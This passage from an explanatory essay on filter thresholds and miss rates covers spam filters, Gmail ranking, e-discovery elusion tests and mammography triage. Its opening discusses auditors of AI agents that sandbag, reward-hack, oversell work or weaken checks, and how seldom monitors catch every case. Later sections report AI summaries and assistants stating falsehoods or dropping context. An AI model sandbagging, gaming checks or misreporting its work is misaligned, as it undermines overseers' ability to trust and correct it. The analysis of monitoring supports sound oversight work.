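| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |

At a base rate of 2%, one flag in four is correct, which many reviewers would find acceptable. At 0.01%, only about one in 626 is correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per flag, finding the 80 cases would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work. A reviewer who tires like the one in Turan's simulation would overlook some of them. An auditor that caught 95% of cases, as the strongest ones might for reward hacking, would raise precision only to 28% at the 2% base rate and 0.19% at the 0.01% base rate.

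To reach 25% precision at the lowest base rate, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.024%, roughly 200 times lower. The alert figures for OpenAI's monitor imply that such a rate is achievable, but they don't show whether a monitor can reach it and still catch 80% of cases.

The calculation assumes that auditors detect overselling and weakened checks as well as they detect sandbagging, which nobody has shown. Blatant cases may be easier to find, but Quan and colleagues' results suggest that sensitivity could be much lower in long, messy sessions.

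### Measuring how common a behaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not good enough when it is very important to catch nearly every case. An estimate can be accurate even if many individual flags are wrong, as long as the error rates are known. With a sensitivity *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

base rate = (share of sessions flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

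If the auditor flags 6.5% of sessions, the base rate is (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2%. This calculation doesn't require checking which flags were correct.

When the behaviour is uncommon, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make the formula's estimate badly wrong. If the auditor's false-alarm rate on these sessions is really 4%, it will flag about 5.5% of them, and the formula will give a base rate of 0.7% instead of 2%. It is safer to have people check a random sample of the flags. Out of 200 flags, about 49 would be correct, a precision of 24.5%. Multiplying this precision by the share of sessions flagged and dividing by the sensitivity gives a base rate of 2%, with a plausible range of about 1.5% to 2.5%.

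For a million sessions, a team could therefore get a useful estimate by reading 200 of the 65,000 flagged transcripts. A team that wanted to stop every case would have to read all 65,000 and would still miss the 4,000 cases the auditor never flagged.

The estimate depends on the auditor's sensitivity. If the auditor catches 55% of cases instead of the assumed 80%, the estimate will be about 1.4% instead of 2%. But a team can still compare the estimates for a new model and an old one to see whether the new one misbehaves more, provided the auditor is equally good at catching both.

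Even estimating how often a behaviour occurs from a sample of flags fails when the behaviour is very rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, a sample of 200 flags would probably contain no real case. The team could conclude only that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about one session in 1,000, which is not very reassuring if a single case could do great harm. Catching every case is even harder. If five agents sandbag and the auditor has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it will catch all five only about a third of the time.

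## Product tests and audits of email triage and news digests

Spam filters were the first triage filters that most people used. A real message in the spam folder is a miss, and junk in the inbox is a false alarm. Spam researchers reverse these terms because they treat spam as the thing to detect.

### Spam and the cost of losing a real message

How bad a miss is depends on what the filter does with the messages it blocks. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, considered three cases:

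- If the filter deletes blocked messages, losing a real one is as bad as letting through 999 pieces of junk.
- If the filter returns them and asks the sender to try a private address, losing one is as bad as letting through nine.
- If the recipient doesn't mind giving senders that extra work, the two errors are equally bad.

If blocking a legitimate message is treated as 999, 9 or 1 times as bad as letting spam through, the filter should block a message only if the chance that it is spam is above 99.9%, 90% or 50%, respectively. The figure of 999 came from a 1998 filter by Sahami, Horvitz and colleagues.

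The same team tested these thresholds on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows the best version of their filter at each ratio, with counts calculated from the percentages in Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues' *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*.

| Cost ratio | Spam threshold | Spam blocked | Real messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
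| 1:1 | 50% | 398 | 2 |
| 9:1 | 90% | 377 | 2 |
| 999:1 | 99.9% | 303 | 0 |

The zero in the last row did not hold for another version of the filter, which blocked 355 pieces of spam at the same threshold but also lost two real messages. If losing a real message counts as 999 times as bad as letting through a piece of spam, that result is more than four times as bad as having no filter.

No version was good enough at that ratio when tested on one researcher's own email. The best one blocked about 226 of 481 spam messages and lost about three of 618 real ones, so he would have been better off deleting the spam by hand. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that such filters needed a safety net. The usual safety net is now the spam folder, which only helps people who look in it.

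### How Priority Inbox ranked email

In 2010, Google introduced Priority Inbox, which moves the emails a Gmail user is most likely to act on to the top of her inbox. In *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater explain how the feature estimates the chance that she will open an email, reply to it or otherwise treat it as important within a set time. It uses hundreds of signals, such as how much of the sender's mail she reads, whether she started the conversation and which words appear in the subject line.

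The score combines a model of all users with a model of how this user differs from them. The system adds the two models' outputs as log odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds. If the general model gives odds of 1 to 4 that the user will act, and the user's own model multiplies them by six, the combined odds are 6 to 4, a 60% chance.

Google also gave each user her own threshold, because people disagreed about how bad a miss was compared with a false alarm and wanted very different amounts of mail marked as important. Google couldn't infer the right amount from their behaviour, since many people open emails that are interesting but not important. The system therefore relied on corrections, and immediately adjusted a user's threshold if she consistently marked emails as more important, or consistently as less important, than the filter had.

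Aberdeen and colleagues tested personal models and personal thresholds on 160,000 emails that users had marked by hand. The general model misclassified 45% of them. Adding personal models reduced the error rate to 38%, and adding personal thresholds reduced it by about as much again, to 31%. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because people mostly mark an email when the filter has got it wrong.

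In a control group, the filter was right about 80% of the time, judged by what users did with their mail. Its miss rate was three to four times its false-alarm rate. That imbalance is easier to defend here than in a spam filter that deletes messages, because a missed email stays in the inbox, further down. Some of the misses were also emails that people opened but didn't consider important.

Accuracy was two or three percentage points higher among people who used Priority Inbox. Google attributes this to presentation bias, meaning the ranking influences what people open. A filter that learns from clicks can therefore seem to improve because people open the items it highlights.

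About 2,000 Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading email than colleagues who received similar amounts. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported that typical users of the feature spent 15% less time on email than other Gmail users. For someone who reads email for an hour a day, these are savings of about four and nine minutes. Google didn't assign people to use the feature at random, so those who chose it may already have been quicker readers. Neither figure measures whether users missed important messages. The employees were also more confident about deleting or archiving emails in bulk, which can cause them to miss an important message that was ranked low.

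### What AI inboxes change

Gmail's Priority Inbox ranks emails, so one it underrates is still on the page. Gmail's AI Inbox writes a list of to-dos and summaries, and users have to open a different view to find an email it leaves out. A summary can also omit an important detail from an email, which a ranking can't do.

Nobody outside Google seems to have published a test of what AI Inbox leaves out, and Google doesn't seem to have published error rates like those it gave for Priority Inbox. The closest evidence is Lucca's test of language models on a single inbox, which can't show how well Google's product works.

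AI Inbox reads only Gmail's Primary tab, and an older test shows how much mail it could miss as a result. The Markup (2020) signed up one Gmail address for political emails and tracked it for four months. Gmail put less than 1% of the campaign emails from House members in battleground states in the Primary tab. It put 63% of Pete Buttigieg's emails there, but sent more than 90% of Bernie Sanders's to Promotions. If Gmail still sorted mail this way, a Sanders supporter's AI Inbox would omit nearly all his emails, however good its language model was. The Markup tested only one address, so other users may have had different results.

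### Political email in spam folders

In a larger audit, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) looked at spam folders during the 2020 American election. They created 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, subscribed them to emails from 236 candidates, and collected about 318,000 emails in five months. The table shows the results for accounts they left untouched.

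| Service | Democratic emails sent to spam | Republican emails sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Outlook | 95.8% | 75.4% |

Yahoo's spam rate was 14 percentage points higher for emails from Democrats than for emails from Republicans. If the subscribers wanted every email they had signed up for, Outlook had the most misses for both parties, although Gmail had the largest gap between the parties.

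Iqbal and colleagues then compared emails from the two parties that had similar topics or similar measurable features, such as length and number of links. The gap in Gmail was still more than 40 percentage points. They concluded that the sender's party "appears to play some role", but their comparison doesn't establish this because they didn't match senders on reputation or on how often recipients had reported their emails as spam. They acknowledged that the filters might have learned from voters' complaints, and said they had no reason to think the companies had created the gap deliberately.

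Gmail responded strongly to corrections. After researchers repeatedly moved all the political emails out of the spam folder, Gmail marked only 5% of Republican emails and no Democratic ones as spam. Outlook's spam rates fell by less than ten percentage points for either party. Simply reading the emails made little difference on any service. Gmail users could therefore correct the filter, but only by opening a folder that most people rarely check.

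### The dispute over Gmail's filter

The Republican National Committee (RNC) cited the audit when it sued Google in October 2022. Its chairwoman said Gmail had sent important end-of-month emails to spam for ten months in a row, according to Fortune (2022). Google replied that "we simply don't filter emails based on political affiliation" and that its filters reflect what users do. The RNC says the problem stopped after it sued, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*.

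Google has won so far. The Federal Election Commission dismissed a related complaint, and in January 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026) reports that the court decided Google was not a "common carrier" under California law (a business that must serve everyone, such as an airline). The ruling therefore doesn't settle why Gmail treated the emails as it did.

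The argument had already resumed in August 2025, when Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson wrote to Google's parent company that he understood that Gmail routinely blocked Republican messages but let through similar Democratic ones. Experts who track spam gave a different explanation in *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (Krebs, 2025). They said WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform, sent email in a more spam-like way than its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. Emails with WinRed links reached spam traps about four times as often as those with ActBlue links. Spam traps are addresses that no real person uses, so email sent to them suggests a careless or bought mailing list.

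The Washington Examiner opinion article *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* accepts that this is the strongest reply to the complaints but argues that it leaves a few companies with too much unaccountable power over political communication. That objection would apply even if the filters were accurate.

Republicans also have evidence that misses cost them money. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a study in which the economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated that WinRed lost 142,126 first-time donations in two periods of 2025 when Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo sent many of its emails to spam. The second period ended when Google stopped using an outside blacklist that, according to Barrabi, had wrongly flagged emails. The $117 million estimate comes to about $820 per lost donation, which seems high for a first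 gift, so it may include later gifts from the same people.

Both sides can be partly right, because a filter that ignores party can still hide far more of one party's email if that party's senders get more complaints or appear on a faulty blacklist. The audit and the donation study are good evidence of unequal effects, but neither shows that Google intended them.

Google has since made it easier for campaigns to reach the inbox. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* that registered campaigns of any party could become "verified senders" from 8 September 2026 if they passed identity checks. They must also keep the share of their emails reported as spam below 0.3% over 14 days. A campaign that sends a million emails in that time could get almost 3,000 complaints and still qualify. Many people delete unwanted email without reporting it, so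 the number of false alarms could be much higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a Democratic strategist who expected the change to flood users with political spam. The programme reduces misses for campaigns and their supporters but increases false alarms for everyone else on the mailing lists.

### Apple's news summaries

In late 2024, Apple began using AI to condense iPhone notifications. Combining several alerts into one summary reduces interruptions but can change their meaning. In December 2024, a summary of BBC alerts falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained. A summary of *New York Times* alerts said "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

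Apple suspended its AI notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. They returned as an option in iOS 26 that September, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning. The warning may lead some people to check the original story, but it doesn't make the summaries more accurate.

These individual cases don't show how often the summaries were wrong. They also reveal only one kind of error, because a publisher can easily notice a false statement under its own name but not an alert that a summary left out.

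### Errors and omissions in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to measure both kinds of error. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found a significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers to questions about the news. Poor sourcing, such as citing a page that didn't support the claim, was the most common problem and affected 31% of answers. It makes an answer hard to check, but the answer may still be correct. The table lists inaccurate statements separately from missing context and compares the BBC's own results with those from an earlier round.

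| Significant problem | All broadcasters, mid-2025 | BBC, December 2024 | BBC, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 14% | 22% | 13% |

The accuracy problems included ChatGPT and two other assistants naming Francis as pope weeks after his death. Missing context could be just as misleading. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024, or 11%. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

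Copilot had significant context problems in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot's answers were the shortest, which fits the idea that a summary's length acts as a threshold for what it includes. Copilot was no worse than the others on accuracy, so a check for false statements alone would have missed its main weakness.

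Each BBC round had a few hundred answers, so the fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance. The fall in missing context is probably real, but it may not come from better models, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

The ratings also depended on who gave them. The share of answers with significant context problems ranged from 4% at one broadcaster to 24% at another, and the assistants' skill in different languages is only one possible reason. Broadcasters have an interest in the result because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. The figures describe models that are now well over a year old, though the EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

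The study is also only partly relevant to news digests, because the journalists chose the questions. They could judge what was missing from an answer, but not whether an assistant would have left out an entire story. Ordinary readers are less able to notice omissions than the journalists were, because they use the assistant to learn about things they don't already know.

### Why omissions are hard to detect

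Checking for omissions by hand is slow, so companies often use a second AI model. The best test of these "AI judges" comes from medicine, where doctors use AI scribes to turn recorded consultations into notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors in earlier audits.

Fox and colleagues checked consultation notes against transcripts, then made flawed copies by removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. AI judges then assessed each version against the transcript. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note was rated below the original in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered. When a fact had been removed, the range was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

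In ordinary use, a judge has only one version of the note and must decide whether to flag it. The table shows how often four methods flagged notes with a missing fact and how often they flagged complete notes.

| Method | Flagged when a fact was missing | Flagged when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the note is accurate and complete | 40% | 32% |
| Score the note eight times and combine the scores | 8% | 6.5% |
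| List the facts, then check each one separately | 25% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 37% | 6.2% |

The first two methods were little better than flagging notes at random. Changing the wording or the number of votes mostly just moved the threshold.

Fox and colleagues think this happens because a false statement gives the judge something to look up in the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. The last two methods partly solve this problem by having the judge list what the doctor and patient established in the transcript, then look for each fact in the note. If one note in ten lacked an important fact, about 40% of the single prompt's flags would be correct, and the prompt would miss almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

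The results may understate what AI judges can do. The eight ordinary designs answered without reasoning first, and a judge from another model family flagged about 20% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%. Fox's company, Composo, uses AI judges, so it has an interest in a better method, but it reported that its existing judge performed close to chance on omissions. None of the test's thresholds carried over to notes from real products, so anyone using these methods would have to set new ones.

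Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Their task differed from the AI judges' task, so the study can't show whether doctors are better at finding omissions. But it suggests that asking a person to approve each draft is a weak safeguard against either kind of error.

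Human-written notes aren't a reliable standard for comparison either. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes from two public collections and found that every one differed from its transcript in some important way. In the larger collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts.

Some of those facts may not have belonged in the note, since a good summary has to leave things out. An omission is a miss only if the fact needed attention, and AI models also disagree about which facts do. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.18. Two models using written criteria reached a kappa of 0.66.

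The same approach could work for an AI inbox, although nobody seems to have tested it there. The owner would write down what counts as important, such as any request with a deadline. A second model would list every such request in the day's emails and check whether each one appears in the summary. It would have to read all the original emails, including the attachments and tabs that the AI inbox ignores.

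## How to count what the filter withheld

People seldom learn about the items a filter hid, so a filter judged only on known problems looks better than it is. In the worked example with 10,000 items, the filter flagged 90 that needed attention. Suppose it hid another 100 that also needed attention, and people discovered ten of those through complaints. The filter's measured sensitivity would be 90% (90 of 100 known problems), but its true sensitivity would be 47% (90 of 190).

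| Hidden problems that come to light | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 47% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 10 | 90% |
| None | 100% |

A company that never hears about its filter's misses will conclude that the filter is perfect. Medical researchers call this verification bias. The bias also affects training, because a filter trained only on reviewed items can't learn from the problems it hid.

People can't reliably judge what a filter missed by reading what it flagged. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident. They refined their searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. About 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, and Grossman and Cormack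 note that people often mistake high precision for high sensitivity.

### Sampling the discards

Checking a random sample of the items a filter discarded, and scaling up the result, gives an estimate of how many it wrongly withheld. Lawyers have developed this practice furthest. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and a large company may have millions to search. Software often decides which ones a lawyer reads, so the other side has good reason to wonder what is in the rest.

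Lawyers call the check an elusion test. The sample comes from all the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over, according to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*. The share of sampled documents found to be relevant, called elusion, estimates the false omission rate.

The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a set of guidelines from 2023, works through an example with two million documents.

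| | Selected as relevant | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 150,000 | 1,850,000 |
| Random sample checked | 400 | 3,400 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 320 (80%) | 68 (2%) |
| Estimated relevant documents | 120,000 ± 5,900 | 37,000 ± 8,700 |

The estimated sensitivity is 120,000 out of 157,000, or 76.4%, with a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the discards, so checking more of the selected documents would hardly reduce it. Under the guidelines, this is a good result, provided that none of the 68 missed documents contains anything both important and new.

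An elusion of 2% here means that the review missed almost a quarter of the relevant documents. In a 2013 case about Biomet hip implants, a judge seems to have mistaken a low elusion for a small share of missed documents. He heard that 0.55% to 1.33% of the documents a keyword search had excluded were relevant, and concluded that a further search would find "a comparatively modest number". The guidelines convert those percentages into 85,800 to 207,480 documents, out of an estimated total of 267,150 to 481,650 relevant ones.

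The sample also has to cover every stage at which documents drop out. If a keyword search keeps 91% of the relevant documents and a later review finds 76% of those, the overall sensitivity is only 69%. Human reviewers make mistakes, so ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents they rejected.

### Agreeing on a target

The two sides in a lawsuit often negotiate a target for sensitivity and how to test whether the review has met it. The side asking for documents usually wants a larger sample than the side that has to check it. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a case about insulin prices in which a judge had to settle arguments over the target, the test and when the review could stop. The parties in another case resolved a similar dispute themselves, according to their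 *Joint Status Report* (2026).

Many lawyers consider a sensitivity of 70% or 75% adequate. Grossman and Cormack argue that such a number means little unless someone independent checks the review. Two competent teams typically agree on no more than about 70% of the documents that one of them calls relevant, so even a careful review may score only 70% when another team checks it. A review that scores 70% against its own team's judgements might score only 49% (70% of 70%) in an independent check.

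One recommendation is to mix the selected and discarded documents and hide from the checker which is which, because a checker who knows that a document was discarded may expect it to be irrelevant.

A higher target isn't always better. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that overshooting the target is a major source of excess cost in a common type of review where the software keeps learning from lawyers' decisions as they read.

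Without an agreement, the other side may never see the results of an elusion test. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a court refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency in the documents they received. A deficiency is hard to show without those estimates, which are some of the best evidence of one. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* points out that the order sets no precedent.

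### When misses are rare

The number of discards a team must check depends very little on the size of the pile, as long as the sample is a small part of it. It depends much more on how rare the relevant items are. The table shows the sample sizes that the Future Society/IEEE guidelines recommend. The last column gives the median margin of error across the possible results.

| Base rate | Discards to check | Margin of error for sensitivity |
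|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 2,230 | ± 4.2 points |
| 5% to 7% | 3,400 | ± 4.9 points |
| 3% to 5% | 5,080 | ± 5.1 points |
| 1% to 2% | 9,570 | ± 6.9 points |
| Below 1% | 12,050 | ± 10.0 points |

Many lawyers instead sample about 2,400 documents whatever the base rate, because a sample of that size has a "margin of error of ±2%". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says it would be more direct to call it "a random sample of size 2,400". The 2% means two percentage points of the whole pile, which for 1.85 million discards is 37,000 documents, as many as the review in the example missed. The real margin is narrower when few documents are relevant, but still wide. By Grossman and Cormack's method, finding 48 relevant documents in a sample of 2,400 would put the number in the pile between 27,000 and 49,000.

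A sample with no misses can still leave many undetected. If 1,600 sampled discards include nothing relevant, the true rate of relevant documents could still be as high as 0.23%, or about 4,300 documents in the same pile. The upper limit is roughly 3.7 divided by the sample size.

In the 10,000-item example, the filter discarded 9,415 items, ten of which were important. A random sample of 400 discards would miss all ten about two times in three. To estimate the false omission rate of 0.1% to within half its value, the team would have to check about 15,000 discards, more than the filter produces in a day. Even then, the team would know only that sensitivity was between about 86% and 95%. For the supercomputing site, where about one alert in 10,000 is linked to an attack, simple random sampling is close to useless.

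A team can estimate misses more precisely with the same number of checks by sampling unevenly. It might check one in ten of the items just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, then count each miss as ten if it came from the first group and 1,000 if it came from the second. This works well if most misses are near the threshold. But if the model scores some misses far below it, each one that turns up in the sample adds 1,000 to the estimate.

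### Two ways to count missed cancers

Sampling is unnecessary if people examined every item before the filter existed. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 114,229 screening mammograms that radiologists in San Francisco had already read. Each woman had at least a year of follow-up, so the 864 cancers in the records included some that the radiologists had missed.

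The researchers scored the scans with an AI model called Mirai and worked out what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring ones. This goes further than the MASAI trial, where a radiologist read every scan. The table compares two thresholds, and the figures in brackets are percentages of the dismissed scans.

| | Threshold of 0.20 | Threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans dismissed | 85,220 | 41,127 |
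| Share of all scans | 75% | 36% |
| Cancers among the dismissed scans | 223 (0.26%) | 49 (0.12%) |
| Cancers radiologists had caught | 141 (0.17%) | 30 (0.07%) |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 5,803 | 2,444 |

At the higher threshold, the AI would have dismissed 223 cancers, but radiologists had also missed 82 of them. Bernstein and colleagues call the rate based on all 223 the gross false omission rate, and the rate based on the other 141 the net rate. The net figure shows how many detected cancers a hospital would lose by introducing the filter, while the gross figure shows how many women with cancer would get an all-clear without a doctor seeing their scan. Once the filter is in use, a hospital can still count the gross misses from follow-up records, but it can count the net ones only if radiologists keep reading some of the dismissed scans.

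Radiologists might also find more cancers in the remaining scans, because they would have fewer to read and cancer would be more common among them. If they found 30% of the cancers they previously missed in those scans, the higher threshold would cause 121 extra misses overall and the lower one would cause none. The 30% is hypothetical, though, and if they found only 10%, the lower threshold would cause about 17 extra misses.

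Bernstein and colleagues call the threshold of 0.20 mathematically optimal because it maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Youden's J weights a missed cancer more heavily than an unnecessary reading by the number of healthy women for each woman with cancer, which is about 131 here. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.05 would add about 44,000 readings and stop the filter from missing 111 cancers that radiologists had caught, or roughly 400 readings per cancer. A hospital that considers a missed cancer 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary reading should therefore prefer the lower threshold. The researchers don't recommend either threshold, and their figures come from a single site.

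### Planted test items

Another way to deal with the rarity of misses is to plant items whose correct answers are known. Many airports do this with baggage scanners. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags, then shows the security officer whether she spotted them. Under European Union rules, many airports must retrain officers whose hit rate is too low, who must then pass a test before they return to screening.

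The hit rate measures how well a reviewer recognises threats that reach her. To test a filter, a team has to plant items in the filter's input. If it plants 200 and the filter flags 180, the filter's sensitivity for such items is 90%, with a plausible range of about 85% to 93%. This takes far less work than checking 15,000 discards, but the result applies to real items only if the planted ones resemble them.

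In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport security officers to rate 600 planted images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% looked wrong in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. Others showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

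Officers who recognise the unrealistic third of planted images as fakes will score too well. The average hit rate at the airport was 88%. If officers caught every image in that third, they caught about 82% of the others, which is a modest difference. But even realistic planted items test a security filter only against threats their designers thought of, so the filter could catch every planted attack and still miss a new kind.

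It is less clear whether planted items keep people alert. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that more frequent targets and regular feedback should help, but their study didn't test this. In the breast screening study described earlier, adding known cancers worked no better than having two people read each image. Planted items also make targets more common, so officers may do worse without them than their hit rate suggests.

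### Errors that leave no trace

Even a better model can't find some misses by reading the same material. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor American households buy food. From October 2027, states where payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the programme's cost. A state can lower its error rate by checking cases before it pays them, but it lacks the staff to check them all.

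The simulation compared two ways to direct reviewers. In one, a language model flagged specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In the other, a statistical model ranked households by their risk of error, and reviewers searched the riskiest cases themselves. The language model can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no sign of it. The statistical model can't identify the job either, but it may rank the household as high-risk because such errors are common in similar households.

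Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) started at or above 6%. The table shows how many of them each approach brought below 6%.

| Approach | Jurisdictions below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Risk-based review only | 25 |
| AI flags first, then risk-based review of unflagged cases | 26 |

Even if the AI flagged every error visible in the files, flags alone would reach the target in only 21 jurisdictions. Massachusetts, for example, ran out of errors that the AI could detect before it reached the target. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases solved this. Where both approaches reached the target, risk-based review alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

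Chohlas-Wood used no real AI system, so these results depend on his assumptions. He assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. If ordinary checks also succeeded 80% of the time, risk-based review would cost only 2.8 times as much as the combination. The 50% may be too high for undisclosed income, since a reviewer who only rereads the file has no more evidence of a hidden job than the AI does. To find one, she would have to ask the applicant or look at other records.

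The same problem affects samples of discards. The simulation could include hidden income only because state auditors re-interview a random sample of households and collect new information. An auditor who only reread the files would have missed many of the same errors as the AI and reported a false omission rate that was too low.

### What the checks cost

Checking discards takes time away from checking flags. The team that can review 200 of its 10,000 daily items finds about 75 of the 100 important ones by reviewing the 200 ranked highest. If it spends ten of those reviews on random discards, it skips the ten lowest-ranked flags, each with about a 9% chance of being important. It loses about one important item a day, or a little over 1% of the 75 it would otherwise find.

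In a year of 250 working days, the team would check 2,500 discards and find about six misses. From that, it could conclude only that the filter's sensitivity was between about 60% and 90%. But if the filter were hiding three important items for every one it flagged, the team would find about five misses in the first month. A small sample is therefore enough to detect a terrible filter, but gives only a rough estimate of a decent one's sensitivity. It makes sense to check many discards when a filter is new or has just changed, and fewer once the results look acceptable.

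Reviewing the riskiest unflagged items, as in the SNAP simulation, catches more problems per hour than random checks. But it can't show how many problems remain among the items that look safe, so a team that wants to know the filter's sensitivity still needs some random checks.

These checks are easiest for large organisations. A sample of 3,400 is less than 0.2% of 1.85 million discards, but more than a third of 9,415. The Future Society/IEEE guidelines advise skipping an exclusion step if checking it would take more resources than the step saves. A full check may be practical for one person's inbox. The woman with the landlord has 190 hidden emails a day, and she could skim a week of subject lines in a little over an hour at three seconds each.

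## Who sets the threshold: rules, incentives and incidents

Several people or organizations can influence the threshold of a single filter. The maker of a heart monitor chooses its factory alarm limits, a hospital may change them, and a nurse decides which alarms to respond to. The table gives an example of each kind of decision-maker from the cases described earlier.

| Who | What they control | Example |
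|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The instructions built into the filter | Anthropic told the first stage of auto mode to lean towards blocking |
| Vendor | The default or recommended range | Epic recommended a range of thresholds for its sepsis model |
| Deploying organisation | The setting in actual use | Meta demanded more confidence before removing posts in 2025 |
| Regulator or court | A minimum standard or target | A judge settled a dispute over the sensitivity target in a lawsuit |
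| Reviewer | How much evidence she needs before she acts | Expert mammographers missed more cancers when cancer was rare |
| User | Corrections and exemptions | Half of Claude Code's command-line users let some commands run without asking |

These choices take effect one after another. If the reviewer acts on only 60% of the real cases she sees, she will act on at most 60% of all real cases, however low the vendor sets the threshold.

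The organisation that uses a filter usually makes the final decision on its threshold. None of the organisations in the table seems to have published how much weight it gave misses relative to false alarms.

### Why the choice is a value judgement

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because an error about the drug could kill people.

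Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can state a probability and leave the decision to the people who must act. Those people may need different thresholds for the same claim. A doctor giving a polio vaccine to children would want stronger evidence that it was safe than a vet giving it to animals.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who states that the probability is 10% has still accepted the claim that 10% is the right figure. Heather Douglas added a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which is that scientists make many uncertain choices before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about which showed cancer. Someone who worried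 more about missing a carcinogen would have reason to count the borderline slides as cancerous.

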